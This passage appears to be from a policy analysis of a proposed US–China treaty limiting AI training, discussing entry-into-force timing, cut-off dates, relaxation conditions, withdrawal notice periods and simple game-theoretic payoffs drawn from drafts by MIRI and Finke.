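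The United States and China could save time by applying the limits provisionally from the day they sign. But either side could easily leave such an arrangement, so it might not be enough to make them stop an expensive project.

### Building faster before a limit begins

A long delay also gives developers a reason to build faster, because the MIRI draft restricts new training but preserves access to existing AI. A company that finished a very large model the day before the agreement took effect could keep using it, but finishing it a day later would break the rules. The company could also train its existing model a little further, since this would count as "post-training", which the draft limits to 10²³ operations.

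Suppose that a state loses 1 point by rushing to build before the deadline. If only one state rushes, it also gains 3 points from its lead when the limits begin, for a net gain of 2, and its rival loses 3. If both rush, neither gets ahead and each loses 1 point. Each state does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so two governments that both want the treaty can face a new prisoners' dilemma while they wait for it to take effect. The rush would also increase the danger that the treaty was meant to reduce.

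Drafters could remove some of the reward by choosing an earlier cut-off date. The Montreal Protocol based its limits on 1986 figures, so a country could not get a higher limit by making more CFCs in 1988. An AI treaty could likewise apply its training limits to every model trained since negotiations began. Companies would then have to retire models that broke the limits, or use them only under supervision.

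A cut-off date would work only if inspectors could establish when developers had trained their models, which is another reason to start reporting early. A government whose companies had just built a powerful model might also refuse to ratify a treaty that took it away. Even if the developers gave up the model, they would keep what they had learned from building it. A short delay before entry into force therefore does more than a cut-off date to prevent a rush to train new models.

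### When the limits should end

Governments also have to decide how an agreement would end or become less strict. Finke calls the requirements for raising a limit on computation "relaxation conditions". Finke surveyed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specified circumstances in which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose.

A fixed end date is easy to check, but it may arrive before AI is any safer. Developers who expected the limits to end could also spend the last months preparing to expand, much as they might rush before the limits began. The agreement could instead raise the limits after a period without serious AI incidents. But a calm period under strict limits does not show that AI would be safe without them, and someone who wanted to keep them could deliberately cause an incident. A council of experts could make a more informed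 judgement, although governments might disagree with its view of the risk.

Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

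A government unsure about the danger may find it easier to join for five years than permanently. But a party that wanted to resume racing could refuse every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire. The Kyoto Protocol had a similar weakness, as Japan, Russia and Canada refused new limits after its first period. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen subset of members could be enough to move to the next phase. This would amount to a second participation threshold, and drafters would again have to decide which states should have a veto.

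### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke would let a state withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up with the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. With a longer notice period, members might still be bound by the limits when the outsider began training. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

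The MIRI draft requires a country to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing. During that time, the country would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making them. It could still face the draft's sanctions and attacks after leaving. Scher and colleagues want withdrawal to be difficult because they fear that if one country left to build superintelligence, others would follow.

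Finke's rule helps members respond to an outsider, while MIRI's gives them time to respond to a member leaving. If the United States or China planned to leave, it could prepare in advance, and four months might give its rival too little time to react. But a government that believed its survival was at stake would be unlikely to disable its chips to keep a promise made years earlier.

Finke assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth. If chip tracking worked well, they would learn of the threat sooner and could accept a longer notice period. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

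Technical measures could make leaving the agreement harder. Scher and colleagues mention chips that need regular approval from several members to keep working, and switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Their draft requires neither measure. The switches would also be a tempting target for sabotage.

### If a key state leaves

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty normally continues even if withdrawals leave it with fewer members than it needed to enter into force. That default would suit an agreement on reporting incidents. But if China left an agreement on limits to AI development, the United States could remain bound by those limits while its main rival exceeded them.

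By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of five powers, allowed any one of them to end the treaty for all five after an initial period, with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

Such a rule can discourage states from leaving. In the earlier two-state model with a danger of 2 points, each state gets 10 points if both show restraint. If one leaves and the other remains bound, the state that leaves gets 12 and the other gets 2. If the departure releases both, both race and get 6 each, so neither gains by leaving.

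The treaty could let the remaining parties decide whether to suspend their limits after a key state left, rather than ending the limits automatically. With a danger of 7 points, the remaining state would get −3 by holding back alone and −4 by racing too, so it would do better to keep the limits. When the danger was low, the departing state would still expect its rival to resume racing.

Only the departure of the United States or China should allow the remaining parties to suspend the limits, since otherwise any small member could threaten to bring down the agreement by leaving. The suspension should also begin only when the withdrawal takes effect, because an earlier start would let the parties race one another during the notice period. Reporting and inspection could continue among the remaining parties even if they suspended the limits.

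### The case against waiting for the United States and China

One objection to all these rules is that the world may not have time to wait for two reluctant governments. Scher and colleagues wrote in the July 2026 version of their draft that the political will for such an agreement still did not exist. They argue that delay makes control harder, because chips spread to more places and governments may build secret facilities. If someone trains a dangerous model in the meantime, an agreement would have to control the use of existing AI as well as the training of new AI, which would require more intrusive inspections.

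Waiting for particular states to ratify also increases their bargaining power, as it did for Russia and Japan under the Kyoto Protocol. The United States and China could demand weaker limits or more control over the agreement in return for ratifying it.

Some researchers doubt that governments should focus on a treaty in the near future. Scholefield and colleagues summarise work by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, and by Huw Roberts and colleagues, that instead recommends strengthening existing bodies such as the United Nations, the G7, technical standards organisations and AI safety institutes. Adopting voluntary rules first could make a later treaty easier to reach.

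The main reply is that limits on development would achieve little if they left out the leading developers. The treaty banning nuclear weapons similarly binds none of the countries that have them. By MIRI's estimate, even an American pause would gain only about six months if China continued, and a pause by countries whose companies are further behind would gain less. Partial limits could also make matters worse if they held back cautious developers and left the frontier to careless ones.

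This reply is convincing for limits on training, but much less so for other duties. Countries can test models sold in their own markets, track chips that pass through their ports or develop better inspection methods without American or Chinese ratification, and they would not fall behind by doing so. But governments might treat these easier steps as a substitute for limits, much as almost every country joined the UN's climate convention without having to cut its emissions. A treaty in stages could require its members to meet again after two years if the United States or China had still not ratified, and to decide publicly whether to keep waiting, change the terms or use their own markets and chip supplies to apply more pressure.
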